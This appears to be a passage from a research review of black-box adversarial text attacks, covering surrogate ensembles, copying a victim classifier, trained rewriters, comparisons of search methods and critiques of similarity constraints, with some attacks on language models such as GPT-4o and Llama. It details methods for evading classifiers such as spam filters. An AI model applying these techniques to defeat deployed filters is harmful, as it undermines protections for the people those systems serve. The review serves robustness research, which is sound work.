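Yuan and colleagues then turned the ensemble's behaviour into a list of rules, such as "in a positive review, replace 'brilliant' with 'brainy'". Enhos and colleagues later found the same replacement by attacking a sentiment classifier directly.

To score a rule, the attacker applies it to every training text with that label and word. For each text, the attacker adds up how much the ensemble's score for the correct category falls and how much its scores for the other categories rise. If "brainy" lowers the positive score from 3.0 to 1.5 and raises the negative score from −1.0 to 0.2, the sum for that text is 1.5 + 1.2 = 2.7. The rule's score is the average of these sums.

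To attack a new text, the attacker applies the highest-scoring rules until 30% of the words have changed, which takes no queries. The table compares the rules with PWWS and the genetic attack, which query the victim directly. "Word counts" are rules that Yuan and colleagues derived without a classifier, by counting how often each word appears with each label in the training data.

| Victim and dataset | Ensemble rules | Word counts | PWWS | Genetic attack |
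|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 63, AG News | 69.0% | 39.6% | 69.1% | 82.4% |
| LSTM, AG News | 75.9% | 45.1% | 64.1% | 80.7% |
| BERT, AG News | 33.0% | 19.7% | 33.2% | 65.5% |
| All 63, MR | 87.7% | 79.0% | 92.0% | 95.8% |
| BERT, MR | 58.3% | 45.1% | 78.5% | 92.8% |

On AG News, the ensemble rules matched PWWS, which needed about 176 queries per text. But PWWS stops as soon as the label changes, while the rules use the full 30% allowance, so they probably alter the texts more. The averages for all 63 classifiers also include the six used to derive the rules.

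The word counts involve no neural network, yet attacks based on them succeeded 79.0% of the time on MR, so much of what transfers there is a pattern in the training data that every classifier learns. For example, "excruciating" appears only in negative reviews, while "harrowing" appears mostly in positive ones. A critic might praise a war film as harrowing but would hardly praise it as excruciating, so there is some reason for a classifier to treat the words differently. Another rule changes "average" to "mediocre" in positive reviews, which makes them less positive.

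Three altered news items fooled all 63 classifiers. One refers to "Chairman Bush" instead of "President Bush", and another to "Nortel Web Corp." instead of "Nortel Networks Corp." A reader could still identify the topic of each, but the names are wrong.

Yuan and colleagues also tested the method on SNLI, using three victim models that had not been used to find the rules. The rules fooled these models on 68.4% to 73.8% of sentence pairs, while TextFooler fooled them on 67.7% to 75.8% with about 25 queries per pair. This is better evidence of transfer to unfamiliar designs, though changing up to 30% of a short sentence can easily change its relation to the other sentence in the pair.

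### SEP-Attack: many candidates from one ensemble

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, argue that earlier ensemble attacks leave much of the information available from their surrogate models unused. Replacement rules ignore differences between texts. Kwon and Lee's attack, which runs TextFooler against an ensemble, ranks words by the effect of deleting them, but each deletion also changes the context of the remaining words. The attack also weights all surrogates equally and passes through the text only once.

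SEP-Attack instead produces 40 candidate texts and sends the victim the ten most promising:

1. The attacker generates random sets of weights for the surrogates and uses a determinantal point process, the method that kept the Bayesian attack's batches varied, to pick four sets that differ from one another.
2. For one set of weights, the attacker ranks the words by deletion and replaces them with the synonyms that most reduce the ensemble's confidence. This continues until about 20% of the words have changed.
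3. The attacker restores original words until the share falls to about 15%. Each time, the attacker restores the word that does the least to revive the ensemble's confidence in the correct label.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 ten times for each set of weights.
5. For each candidate, the attacker swaps some replacements for other synonyms and measures the ensemble's confidence again. The attacker keeps the ten candidates whose variants leave the ensemble least confident in the correct label.

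The last step looks for texts that still mislead the ensemble when a word is replaced with a synonym. Such a text is more likely to fool a victim that differs slightly from the surrogates than one that misleads the ensemble more strongly but stops working after a single synonym change.

Liu and colleagues attacked BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network. For each victim, they used the other two models and two relatives of BERT as surrogates. The table gives attack success rates against BERT on 500 texts per dataset. SEP-Attack succeeds on a text if any of its ten altered versions fools the victim.

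| Attack | Query budget | MR | AG News | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-Attack | 10 | 70.2% | 58.8% | 93.0% | 99.1% |
| Ensemble rules | 10 | 38.0% | 22.4% | 42.7% | 25.9% |
| Kwon and Lee's attack | 10 | 19.1% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 37.4% |
| Blockwise Bayesian Attack | 100 | 61.7% | 40.5% | 44.0% | 45.4% |
| HQA-Attack | 100 | 61.4% | 33.0% | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| TextFooler | 100 | 47.1% | 18.8% | 14.8% | 7.1% |

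SEP-Attack's advantage over direct attacks depends on the small query budget. On long reviews, TextFooler would often use up 100 queries before it finished ranking the words. With more queries, the Bayesian attack succeeded on 99.6% of IMDB reviews in its designers' own test. SEP-Attack is therefore most useful against a service that blocks or charges for repeated queries.

Most of the attack's advantage over other ensemble attacks seems to come from changing more words than the final limit allows and then restoring some. When Liu and colleagues raised the temporary limit from 17.5% to 20% and kept the final limit unchanged, success on AG News rose from 50.2% to 58.8%. Using random weights instead of the varied sets lowered success by only 1.5 percentage points, and skipping the final selection lowered it by 0.4. On Yelp, the final selection appears to add 6.4 points, but that figure relies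 on a 99.1% success rate for the complete attack, which three other tables give as 93.0%. If 93.0% is right, the gain is 0.3 points.

Another reason for caution about the MR results is that some test sentences may have been in the training data. Liu and colleagues' BERT classifier labels 96.7% of the unaltered sentences correctly, compared with 86.0% in Jin and colleagues' test of TextFooler.

Liu and colleagues report no test with human readers, and their examples include some poor replacements. In one IMDB review, the attack changed "an engaging story" to "an implicate story", which makes no sense, and "good performances" to "adequate performances", which weakens the praise.

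### Copying the victim model

A surrogate is more useful if it makes the same mistakes as the victim. An attacker who can query the victim in advance can train a copy with this aim:

1. The attacker collects unlabelled texts of the kind the victim handles, such as restaurant reviews.
2. The attacker sends each text to the victim and records its label, or its scores if the service reveals them.
3. The attacker trains a new classifier to reproduce these answers, including the wrong ones.
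4. The attacker crafts altered texts on the copy and sends them to the victim.

The copy runs on the attacker's own computer, so its gradients are available. With the gradient for a word's vector, the attacker can estimate the effect of replacing that word without running the copy:

change in error ≈ (new word's vector − old word's vector) · gradient

Suppose the vector for "superb" is (0.9, 0.2), the vector for "splendid" is (0.7, 0.5) and the gradient is (−0.5, 1.0). The difference between the vectors is (−0.2, 0.3), so the estimated change is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. For "excellent", with a vector of (0.8, 0.2), the estimate is 0.05, so the attacker would try "splendid" first. The estimate can be wrong because the gradient is reliable only for small changes to the vector and replacing a word can make a large one, so the attacker still has to test the few words with the highest estimates on the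 copy.

Copying the target model saves queries only if the attacker has enough texts to attack. Suppose the copy takes 5,000 queries and submitting each finished text takes one more, while a direct attack takes 400 queries per text. Copying then uses fewer queries in total if there are at least 13 texts. But if the direct attack succeeds 90% of the time and the transferred texts only 30%, the attacker needs about 38 texts before copying uses fewer queries per success.

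Attacks prepared on a copy may also transfer poorly even when the copy agrees with the victim on ordinary reviews. Altered reviews contain unusual words and combinations, which may be rare among the texts the attacker used for copying, so the two models can respond to them differently.

Vijayaraghavan and Roy observed in 2019 that researchers had copied image classifiers in this way but had done little of the kind with text.

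### Victims whose labels vary

Some classifiers can return several labels, or a label that isn't on the list they were given. A multi-label classifier might tag a message as "joy", "surprise" and "love", and a language model might answer "happy" when the instructions offered only "joy". *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) attacks these classifiers using a rough copy of the model that learns broader categories.

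The attacker sends 50 texts to the victim and turns each text and its returned labels into a vector. A clustering program sorts the vectors into three groups, which might correspond roughly to positive, negative and neutral messages. The attacker trains a surrogate to predict a text's group, then alters each new text to move it towards the group farthest from it in meaning. The attack stops when the surrogate's prediction changes or the text becomes too different from the original.

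For victim models that assign multiple labels to a text, Wang and colleagues measure the share of the original labels that disappear. If "joy", "surprise" and "love" become "joy" and "anger", the score is two-thirds, because two of the three original labels are gone. With one altered text per original, the average scores ranged from 29% to 53% across three victim models and two datasets.

They also attacked two language models from OpenAI. The Emotion dataset has six emotions, and SST5 has five grades of sentiment.

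| Victim and dataset | One altered text | Best of five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Emotion | 40.8% | 63.7% |
| GPT-4.1, Emotion | 50.3% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o, SST5 | 32.0% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4.1, SST5 | 50.8% | 80.7% |

Any change of label counts as a success here, including a change from "very positive" to "positive". People can find such neighbouring labels hard to tell apart, and a harmless rewording might change the model's prediction. Wang and colleagues did not test how often random synonyms change the label, so it is unclear how much of the success comes from the surrogate.

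The surrogate, a 12-layer network, is trained for three epochs on 50 texts in batches of 32. That amounts to only six updates, so it is unlikely to reproduce the victim's behaviour in any detail.

### Using a surrogate only to rank words

An attacker can also rank words with a surrogate model and query the victim when choosing replacements. *Explain2Attack* (Hossam, Le and colleagues, 2020) trains two networks together. The first selects a few words from a text and the second predicts the label from those words alone, so the first learns to pick informative words. The attacker then uses only the first network to rank the words in new texts, and replaces them as TextFooler does.

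The training data comes from a related dataset, such as Yelp for an attack on an IMDB classifier. This assumes that words such as "wonderful" matter in both.

Against BERT on IMDB, the attack was about as successful as TextFooler and needed an average of 874 queries instead of 981. Against a convolutional network, it needed about 40 fewer queries than TextFooler. The reduction of 107 queries against BERT is only half of the 215 or so that TextFooler uses to rank the words in an average review. The learned ranking must be less accurate than TextFooler's, so the attacker has to try more replacements.

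The average number of changed words rose from 18.7 to 22 against BERT, and from 5.8 to 9.1 against the convolutional network. Hossam and colleagues divide the number of queries by the number of changed words and present the lower result as an advantage, but an attack can lower this ratio by changing more words than it needs to.

On MR, whose sentences are short, the attack could save few ranking queries, and against BERT it used slightly more queries than TextFooler. Hossam and colleagues also tried several training datasets and reported the best result for each victim. A real attacker would have to query the victim to find out which dataset worked best.

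### Training a program to alter texts

Vijayaraghavan and Roy train a neural network to rewrite the whole text, so the attacker does not have to search for changes to each text. The network first learns from five million pairs of paraphrases, some with added spelling changes. It might learn to turn "movie was good" into "film is gud". This first stage teaches it to rewrite texts, but not which rewrites fool the victim.

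The network then learns by reinforcement, trying different outputs and becoming more likely to produce those that earn high rewards. The reward depends on whether the rewrite fools the victim, how well it preserves the meaning, and how closely its wording matches the original. For each text, the network produces one rewrite by random sampling and another by always choosing the most likely next word. If the sampled rewrite earns a reward of 0.8 and the other earns 0.5, training makes the sampled one more likely, in proportion to the difference of 0.3. If the sampled rewrite earns less than the other, training makes it less likely.

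Part of the network also learns to imitate the victim's predictions, which helps it find the words worth changing. Vijayaraghavan and Roy trained the rewriter on texts that were not in the victim's training data. An attacker today could skip this training and ask a language model for rewrites, but those rewrites would not be adapted to the victim.

*RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains only the part that proposes replacements. It starts with BERT, which can already suggest words for a gap, and adjusts about 0.6 million of its 109.5 million parameters. During training, the program replaces words or punctuation at random positions. Its reward is a weighted average of the fall in the victim's confidence and the similarity between the original and altered texts.

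Unlike the rewriter's, this program's published training formula does not compare each output with a second one. A useless replacement that keeps the text similar to the original still earns a positive reward and becomes more likely, though a useful one gains more. This usually makes learning noisier.

To attack a new text, the attacker ranks its words by the effect of deleting each one, takes the program's suggestions for the most important words, and keeps the suggestions that lower the victim's confidence most. Chen and colleagues report that this reduced BERT's accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI to about 2% within 20 queries.

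The program can suggest any of the 30,522 entries in BERT's vocabulary, not only synonyms. In one example, it replaces the full stop at the end of "stood out among those people." with the letter "g". BERT had been 92% confident that this sentence followed from the first, but now labels the pair neutral. A reader would see "peopleg" as a typing error, so this attack is valid. Other replacements could easily change how the two sentences relate, and the similarity part of the reward only discourages them. An accuracy of 2% is therefore hard to compare with results for attacks that allow only synonyms.

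### When preparation queries should count

A query to the victim counts the same whether the attacker sends it during preparation or during the attack, so it makes sense to divide the preparation queries among all the texts attacked afterward. If preparation takes T queries and each of n texts takes q more, the average is q + T/n queries per text.

T is only 50 for Wang and colleagues' attack. With T included, an attacker with 50 texts would use two queries per text instead of the reported one, and an attacker with 1,000 texts would use 1.05.

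Training an attacker takes many queries, but the average per text falls as the attacker is used on more texts. If training takes 10,000 queries and each attack takes 20, the average is 120 queries per text for 100 texts and 21 for 10,000 texts. A trained attacker might therefore suit a spammer who keeps attacking the same filter, but not someone who wants to get a single review past a filter.

Chen and colleagues leave training queries out of their count because they train against cheap models that run offline. That is reasonable if the attacker trains on one model and attacks another, since the victim never receives the training queries. But in their classifier experiments, they train the program against the same BERT classifier they later attack. If that classifier runs on the attacker's computer, the attacker could probably use its gradients too. If it belongs to someone else, the training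 queries should count.

Yuan and colleagues' rules are prepared on a public dataset and need no queries, but the attacker needs labelled texts similar to the victim's training data. Such texts are easy to find for film reviews, but a company may train its spam filter on private messages, which are harder to obtain.

### Why transfer is often weaker than direct querying

On AG News, PWWS fooled an LSTM on 64.1% of items when it queried the LSTM directly. It fooled a convolutional network on 76.1% of items, and 34.3% of those successful texts also fooled LSTMs. A transfer attack from the convolutional network would therefore succeed on only about 26% of all items.

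Chance differences in training account for part of the gap. Yuan and colleagues trained two copies of a two-layer bidirectional LSTM with the same data, design and embeddings, and only about 69% of the texts that fooled one also fooled the other. Even if an attacker copied the victim's design and training data exactly, nearly a third of the texts that fooled the copy would fail against the victim.

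Differences in design add to this, as the shortfalls for tokenisation and architecture show. SEP-Attack's results on language models are consistent with this. Its success rate against Meta's Llama 3 8B was 38.7% on AG News and 65.0% on Yelp, compared with 58.8% and 93.0% against BERT. But Llama 3 also differs from the surrogates in size and training data, so these results don't isolate the effect of its design.

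An attacker who queries the victim directly can also adapt to its answers. Wang and colleagues found that trying five texts instead of one raised success against GPT-4o on Emotion from 40.8% to 63.7%, so even a few answers help. Success would have reached about 93% if the five texts had succeeded independently, but they tend to fail on the same originals. Sending more texts from the same surrogate is therefore only a partial substitute for a search that adapts to the victim's answers.

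Many attacks stop as soon as the surrogate's label changes. The surrogate may then only narrowly misclassify the text, while the victim still classifies it correctly. SEP-Attack and the replacement rules both keep changing words beyond that point, and both do better than ordinary transfer. When Wang and colleagues replaced their barely trained surrogate with Claude, a language model from Anthropic, success against OpenAI's models fell by about 23 percentage points, although Claude is presumably much more like the victims. The altered texts also became slightly more similar to the originals, so the weaker surrogate may have worked better because the attack changed more before stopping. Researchers could test this by crafting texts on one surrogate with and without early stopping, then comparing them at the same modification rate. None of these three papers reports such a test.

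## Controlled comparisons of search methods and constraints

A new attack can owe its higher success rate to looser constraints rather than a better search. TextFooler's lead over the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues may be an example. According to Morris and colleagues, a replacement word needed a similarity of only 0.5 to the original word in TextFooler, compared with 0.75 in the genetic attack. (The paper by Jin and colleagues gives TextFooler's minimum as 0.7, but the version that Morris and colleagues tested used 0.5.)

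Zhang and colleagues (2019) claimed that their sampling method beat the genetic attack. Yoo and colleagues point out that the genetic attack requires altered texts to keep their meaning, while the sampling method does not.

Two experiments from 2020 separate the effect of the search method from that of the constraints. Yoo and colleagues held the constraints fixed and varied the search method, while Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search method and varied the constraints. The papers share three authors and both use the TextAttack library, so they are not fully independent.

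### How programs check the constraints

Morris and colleagues describe four types of constraint, which cover meaning, grammar, overlap with the original text, and whether a reader would find the altered text suspicious. A search can test thousands of altered texts, so a program has to check them, and each of the usual checks misses some texts that violate the constraints.

The simplest check on meaning is to require a minimum similarity between the vectors of the old and new words. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, measured how well this similarity separates suitable synonyms from other replacements, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.98 for antonyms, which counter-fitting pushes away from the original word, and at least 0.90 for random words, but only 0.63 for synonyms of a different sense of the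 word. For example, in "I highly recommend it", "commend" is a suitable replacement for "recommend" and "urge" isn't, although WordNet lists both as synonyms.

For other forms of the same word, such as "recommends", the score was 0.43, which is worse than chance. These forms are usually closer to the original word than its true synonyms are. A stricter threshold therefore favours changes that keep the meaning but often break the grammar.

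PWWS has no check of this kind. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 of its replacements in AG News items and found that 20% matched the sense in which the original word was used, while 75% matched a different sense of that word. They used a program to identify the sense of each word, so its mistakes may account for some of the mismatches.

Many attacks also use a sentence encoder to compare the original and altered texts, or just the words around each change. Chiang and Lee found that the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses, gives about the same similarity score for antonym substitutions as for synonym substitutions. Even when they replaced ten words with random common words, the similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or more. Attacks typically set the minimum similarity at about 0.85 or lower.

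*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) gives an example from SNLI. The first sentence is "Two bearded men sit side by side", and BERT correctly predicts that "Two men are sitting down" follows from it. When the second sentence is changed to "Two women are standing down", BERT correctly predicts a contradiction. The encoder wrongly gives the two versions of the second sentence a high similarity score of 0.93, so an attack that relied on it would count the changed prediction as a success.

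Morris also tested BERTScore, which uses BERT to match each word in one text with the words in the other. He ran two attacks at a range of similarity thresholds. One replaced words with synonyms to fool a classifier, and the other replaced at least three words with antonyms while trying to keep the similarity high. A good constraint lets the first attack succeed often and the second rarely. On a scale from 0 to 1 for this, the Universal Sentence Encoder scored between 0.38 and 0.73 and BERTScore between 0.29 and 0.59, and the encoder did better in all nine tests. Morris calls BERTScore nearly ineffectual as a constraint.

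In the same tests, the synonym attack succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attack. Morris takes this as a sign that most successful attacks expose real errors in the classifier. The comparison may favour the encoders too much, because Morris required three antonyms, and a single one can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

To keep sentences grammatical, TextFooler requires the new word to be the same part of speech as the old one, but the new word can still have the wrong form. For example, TextFooler changed "A grating, emaciated flick" to "A grates, lanky flick". LanguageTool, an open-source proofreading program with thousands of rules for English, catches some of these errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 sentences in which it found no mistakes and put an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence into the wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per sentence,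 so it missed more than three-quarters of them.

Overlap is easy to measure by counting changed words or letters, but a small change can greatly alter meaning. For example, TextFooler replaced "hardly" with "just" in "always watchable yet hardly memorable".

Researchers often use perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, to guess whether the text would look suspicious. Morris used a related check in his antonym attack. He rejected any replacement to which GPT-2 assigned less than about a seventh of the original word's probability. "Two women are standing down" still passed, though a reader might find it odd.

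### Changing only the search method

Yoo and colleagues gave each search method the same texts, candidate sets and constraints. They attacked BERT on Yelp, MR and SNLI, and an LSTM on Yelp and MR. They tested each of these five pairs with replacements from counter-fitted vectors, HowNet and WordNet separately, for 15 settings in total. No method could change the same word twice, and queries were unlimited.

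Every replacement had to be the same part of speech as the original word. Replacements from word vectors also needed a word similarity and a BERTScore of at least 0.9. HowNet replacements had to meet the same BERTScore minimum but not the word similarity one, and WordNet replacements needed a similarity of at least 0.9, measured with the Universal Sentence Encoder.

The table shows results for BERT on Yelp reviews. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries per successful attack.

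| Search method | Vectors | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, random word order | 29.9%, 61 | 72.3%, 279 | 53.9%, 118 |
| Greedy, words ranked by deletion | 33.7%, 189 | 91.9%, 364 | 54.3%, 238 |
| Greedy, words ranked as in PWWS | 35.3%, 259 | 95.1%, 1,300 | 58.2%, 395 |
| Greedy over all remaining words | 39.5%, 810 | 93.2%, 3,668 | 63.2%, 1,480 |
| Beam search keeping eight texts | 42.7%, 5,546 | 95.6%, 19,810 | 67.3%, 9,674 |
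| Genetic algorithm | 37.6%, 5,098 | 89.3%, 11,015 | 62.1%, 8,257 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2%, 20,279 | 96.6%, 62,346 | 74.9%, 28,971 |

When replacements came from word vectors, particle swarm search succeeded 17 percentage points more often than greedy search in random order, but used over 300 times as many queries. The choice of replacements and constraints mattered much more. Greedy search that ranked words by deletion succeeded on 33.7% of the reviews with word vectors and 91.9% with HowNet. HowNet offers more replacements, and BERTScore was the only check on the meaning of the resulting texts. Given Morris's results for BERTScore, many of these texts are probably invalid.

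Across all 15 settings, the swarm's success rate averaged only 1.2 percentage points higher than that of beam search with eight texts. The swarm needed 6.3 times as many queries, excluding an outlier (BERT on SNLI with vectors), or 10.8 times as many with it included. Nearly three-quarters of the swarm's total lead in success rate comes from the three settings with BERT on Yelp. In the other 12, its lead averaged 0.4 points.

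A more thorough search can also produce better texts under the same constraints. Yoo and colleagues compared the altered versions of texts on which every method had succeeded. On Yelp, with substitutes chosen using word vectors, beam search that kept eight candidate texts at each step changed 3.2% of the words and raised perplexity by 20%, while greedy search that ranked words by deletion changed 6.9% and raised perplexity by 47%. Greedy search with a ranking makes the best available change to the top-ranked word even if changing another word would help more, so it tends to need more changes.

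Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and greedy search with word ranking for longer ones. On Yelp and MR, ranking methods did best when few queries were allowed, but full greedy search and beam search overtook them as the limit rose. On SNLI's short sentences, the benefit of ranking the words did not justify the queries it required.

### When there is little to search

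A strict word-similarity threshold can leave too few replacements for the search method to matter. Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, counted the neighbours of each of the 65,713 words in the counter-fitted vector space. At a minimum similarity of 0.9, a word had 0.72 neighbours on average. If the words in reviews are typical, a 20-word review has about 14 possible replacements, and the checks on part of speech and BERTScore remove some of those.

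Berger and colleagues also tested an attack on BERT that picks positions in the text and allowed replacements at random, keeps any change that improves the score, and stops when the label changes or it reaches a limit. On MR with the strict constraints, this succeeded on 17.3% of the sentences, compared with 17.0% for ranking by deletion and 20.6% for full greedy search. The random attack had a slight advantage because it could change a word more than once, which the other methods could not.

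Without any constraints, the random attack succeeded on 98.7% of MR sentences with an average of 16 queries, and full greedy search succeeded on all of them with an average of 1,112. But the random attack changed 37.5% of the words, while greedy search changed only 9.2%. When almost any method can fool the classifier, the success rate doesn't distinguish good search methods from bad ones, though the modification rate still does.

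Berger and colleagues conclude that the constraints in this benchmark are too strict, and the victim models too easy to fool, for useful research on search methods. Their criticism applies best to short texts with replacement words chosen using word vectors. Yoo and colleagues found larger differences between search methods on Yelp, where the reviews are much longer.

### Genetic search against two kinds of greedy search

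Morris and colleagues also compared search methods, using TextFooler's constraints on MR. The genetic algorithm fooled BERT on 95.0% of the sentences, and TextFooler's own search fooled it on 91.1%. This result seems to contradict Yoo and colleagues' conclusion that the genetic algorithm often does worse than simple greedy methods.

The two papers use different greedy methods as their main comparison. In Yoo and colleagues' results, the genetic algorithm outperforms TextFooler's method, which ranks words by deletion, in 14 of the 15 settings. It does worse than full greedy search, a stronger method, in only five settings, all on Yelp. It compares poorly mainly with beam search, which succeeds at least as often in 14 settings and uses fewer queries in 11.

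In Morris and colleagues' comparison, the genetic algorithm needed an average of 3,226 queries and TextFooler's search needed 77. With stricter constraints, the genetic algorithm had a success rate of 12.0% and averaged 4,432 queries, while TextFooler's search had a success rate of 10.6% and averaged 27. TextFooler's lead in its designers' own tests therefore seems to have come from looser constraints, not a better search.

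### Asking readers where to set the thresholds

To test whether existing constraints work, Morris and colleagues had ten online workers judge each of 100 successful adversarial texts per attack and dataset. The workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) whether the changes preserved the original meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both below the 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues had proposed as the minimum for a valid text.

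Raters were asked about the changes rather than about overall similarity because people tend to call two texts similar when most of the words are the same, even if the meaning differs. This tendency may help explain why earlier studies reported better results. The gap between TextFooler and the genetic attack is harder to interpret, because TextFooler attacked BERT and the genetic attack targeted an LSTM.

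Other workers saw original and altered MR sentences in random order and judged which ones a computer had changed. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They identified 57% of the altered sentences and mistook 19% of the originals for altered ones.

Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to choose stricter thresholds:

1. They showed workers pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. From the answers, they set the minimum word similarity at 0.9.
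2. With that threshold in place, they generated texts at minimum sentence similarities from 0.95 to 0.99, and workers rated 100 texts at each level. At 0.98, the workers on average agreed that the meaning was the same.
3. They added LanguageTool and rejected any change that introduced a new error.

The resulting attack is stricter than TextFooler but uses the same search method. The table shows its success rate against BERT with all three constraints and with each one removed in turn.

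| Dataset | TextFooler | Stricter attack | No word threshold | No sentence threshold | No grammar check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% | 15.0% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% | 5.8% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% | 11.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% | 31.2% | 9.0% |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% | 44.4% | 15.4% |

(TextFooler's success rate on MR is 86.6% here and 91.1% in the comparison with the genetic algorithm. Morris and colleagues do not explain the difference.)

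The stricter attack produced better texts. Average ratings for meaning rose from 3.37 to 4.18 on MR and from 3.41 to 4.06 on IMDB, but only to 3.94 on Yelp, just below the proposed minimum. Workers trying to spot altered MR sentences were now right 58.8% of the time. In a review that mentions "some clever bits", TextFooler changed "bits" to "smithereens", while the stricter attack changed it to "traits".

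Most of the fall in success comes from the word-similarity threshold. Without it, the attack fooled BERT on IMDB slightly more often than TextFooler did, even with a minimum sentence similarity of 0.98, perhaps because replacing a single word in a long review hardly changes the encoder's output, so the sentence check rejects few replacements. Morris and colleagues also replaced the Universal Sentence Encoder with a version of BERT trained to judge similarity, so some of the fall may come from the new encoder rather than the higher threshold.

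Removing the grammar check made almost no difference, but the remaining texts were not necessarily grammatical. Chiang and Lee found that the stricter attack often puts a verb into the wrong form. The high word threshold favours such changes, and LanguageTool misses most of them. Morris and colleagues report no new grammatical errors, but they measured errors with the same program the attack used to filter its texts.

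### A sentence check that compares the wrong texts

TextFooler's sentence check can compare each altered text with the previous version instead of the original. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of this in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They ran TextFooler with the Universal Sentence Encoder and different thresholds on AG News and on Yelp reviews of fewer than 80 words.

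| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Success, AG News | Success, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.88, compared with the previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.88, compared with the original | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85, compared with the original | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90, compared with the original | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90, compared with the original | 7.5% | 11.1% |

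TextFooler's sentence similarity check normally doesn't compare candidates with the original text, and it barely affects the success rate. Comparing them with the original reduces success on AG News by 60 percentage points, even with both thresholds unchanged. Two papers could therefore report the same minimum similarity of 0.88 and still apply very different constraints.

### Training classifiers on altered texts

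Researchers often try to make a classifier harder to fool by adding altered texts to its training data. Morris and colleagues tested whether texts from the stricter attack work better than TextFooler's. From 9,595 MR training sentences, TextFooler produced 7,382 texts that fooled the classifier, and the stricter attack produced 825. They added each set to the original data and trained BERT five times with different random starting values.

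Adding TextFooler's texts to BERT's training data slightly lowered its accuracy on ordinary sentences, while adding texts from the stricter attack slightly raised it. Neither set made BERT significantly harder to fool. The sets differ greatly in size, so the effect on accuracy may reflect the number of added texts as well as their quality.

Alzantot and colleagues had also found no benefit from this kind of training, but Jin and colleagues had reported one. Morris and colleagues saw large differences between training runs and suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained only one model per dataset and happened to get a good result.

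The effect of adversarial training may also depend on the dataset. When Hauser and colleagues added TextFooler's altered texts to the training data, the attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 56.2% on AG News but rose from 90.5% to 95.1% on Yelp. Another method, which needs less computation and replaces important words with random neighbours during training, reduced the rate to 52.4% on AG News and 29.8% on Yelp.

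This may work partly because attacks rely on rare words. On AG News, the words that TextFooler replaced appeared a median of 736 times in the training data, while their replacements appeared a median of 18 times. The classifier therefore had few examples from which to learn how the replacements relate to the label.

### Whether the strict thresholds reject valid texts

Hauser and colleagues object that thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98 reject many changes that readers accept. Morris and colleagues set each threshold at a level where readers agreed on average, but some replacements below that level are also valid. For example, if a third of the replacements with a similarity of 0.8 preserve the meaning, a threshold of 0.9 rejects that third along with the rest.

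The fall from 86.6% to 10.6% on MR therefore has two causes. The stricter constraints exclude many invalid texts that had counted as successes, but they also exclude some valid ones. Berger and colleagues' count of neighbours shows that many words have no permitted replacement, which suggests that the second effect could be large. The low success rates are good evidence that most of TextFooler's successes depended on loose constraints, but weaker evidence that BERT would withstand an attack that could use every valid replacement.

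Hauser and colleagues' results at intermediate thresholds partly answer the objection. At a word similarity of 0.7 and a sentence similarity of 0.85, which they do not consider especially strict, TextFooler succeeded on 22.5% of AG News items and 42.6% of Yelp reviews. These rates are well below the original ones but far from negligible. Studies with human readers are needed to determine how many of the remaining texts are valid.

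Morris and colleagues limit their conclusion to attacks that replace words with synonyms. They leave open how BERT would respond to paraphrases of whole sentences that reliably keep the meaning and grammar. They also note that some attackers need fewer constraints, and for those attackers the success rates measured under strict constraints would be too low.

### Similarity checks in work on language models

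Some recent attacks use a language model to check the altered text. In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), a language model rates the similarity of the original and altered sentences from 1 to 10, and raising the minimum rating makes it harder for the attack to succeed. *LBA* (2026), which introduces a label-only attack, reports similarity from the Universal Sentence Encoder, perplexity and the number of new grammatical errors. It also reports how often GPT-4o gives the altered text its original label. This tests validity more directly than a similarity score does, but GPT-4o can also misread an altered text, the problem Morris described for sentence encoders.

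Older checks are still in use. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), which studies attacks on language models that review research papers, cites BERTScores of about 0.98 as evidence that TextFooler and BERT-Attack preserve meaning.

The closest recent parallel to Morris and colleagues' experiment is *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026). It reports an attack that rewords questions to make a language model hallucinate, or give an answer with no basis in fact or in the text it was given. The attack uses gradients, so it is not black-box, and it was tested on versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 with about 1 billion parameters. After the search, a stricter test requires the original and reworded questions each to follow from the other.

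With minimum similarities from 0.75 to 0.95, nearly every attack seemed to succeed, but the stricter test rejected most of the altered questions. The strictest threshold, 0.99, produced the highest share of questions that passed and the most valid successes, with final success rates of 20.0% for Gemma and 16.7% for Llama. With a looser threshold, the search could stop at an invalid question before it found a valid one. Raising a threshold therefore does not always leave the attacker with fewer valid texts, although this result comes from a different task and a different kind of search.

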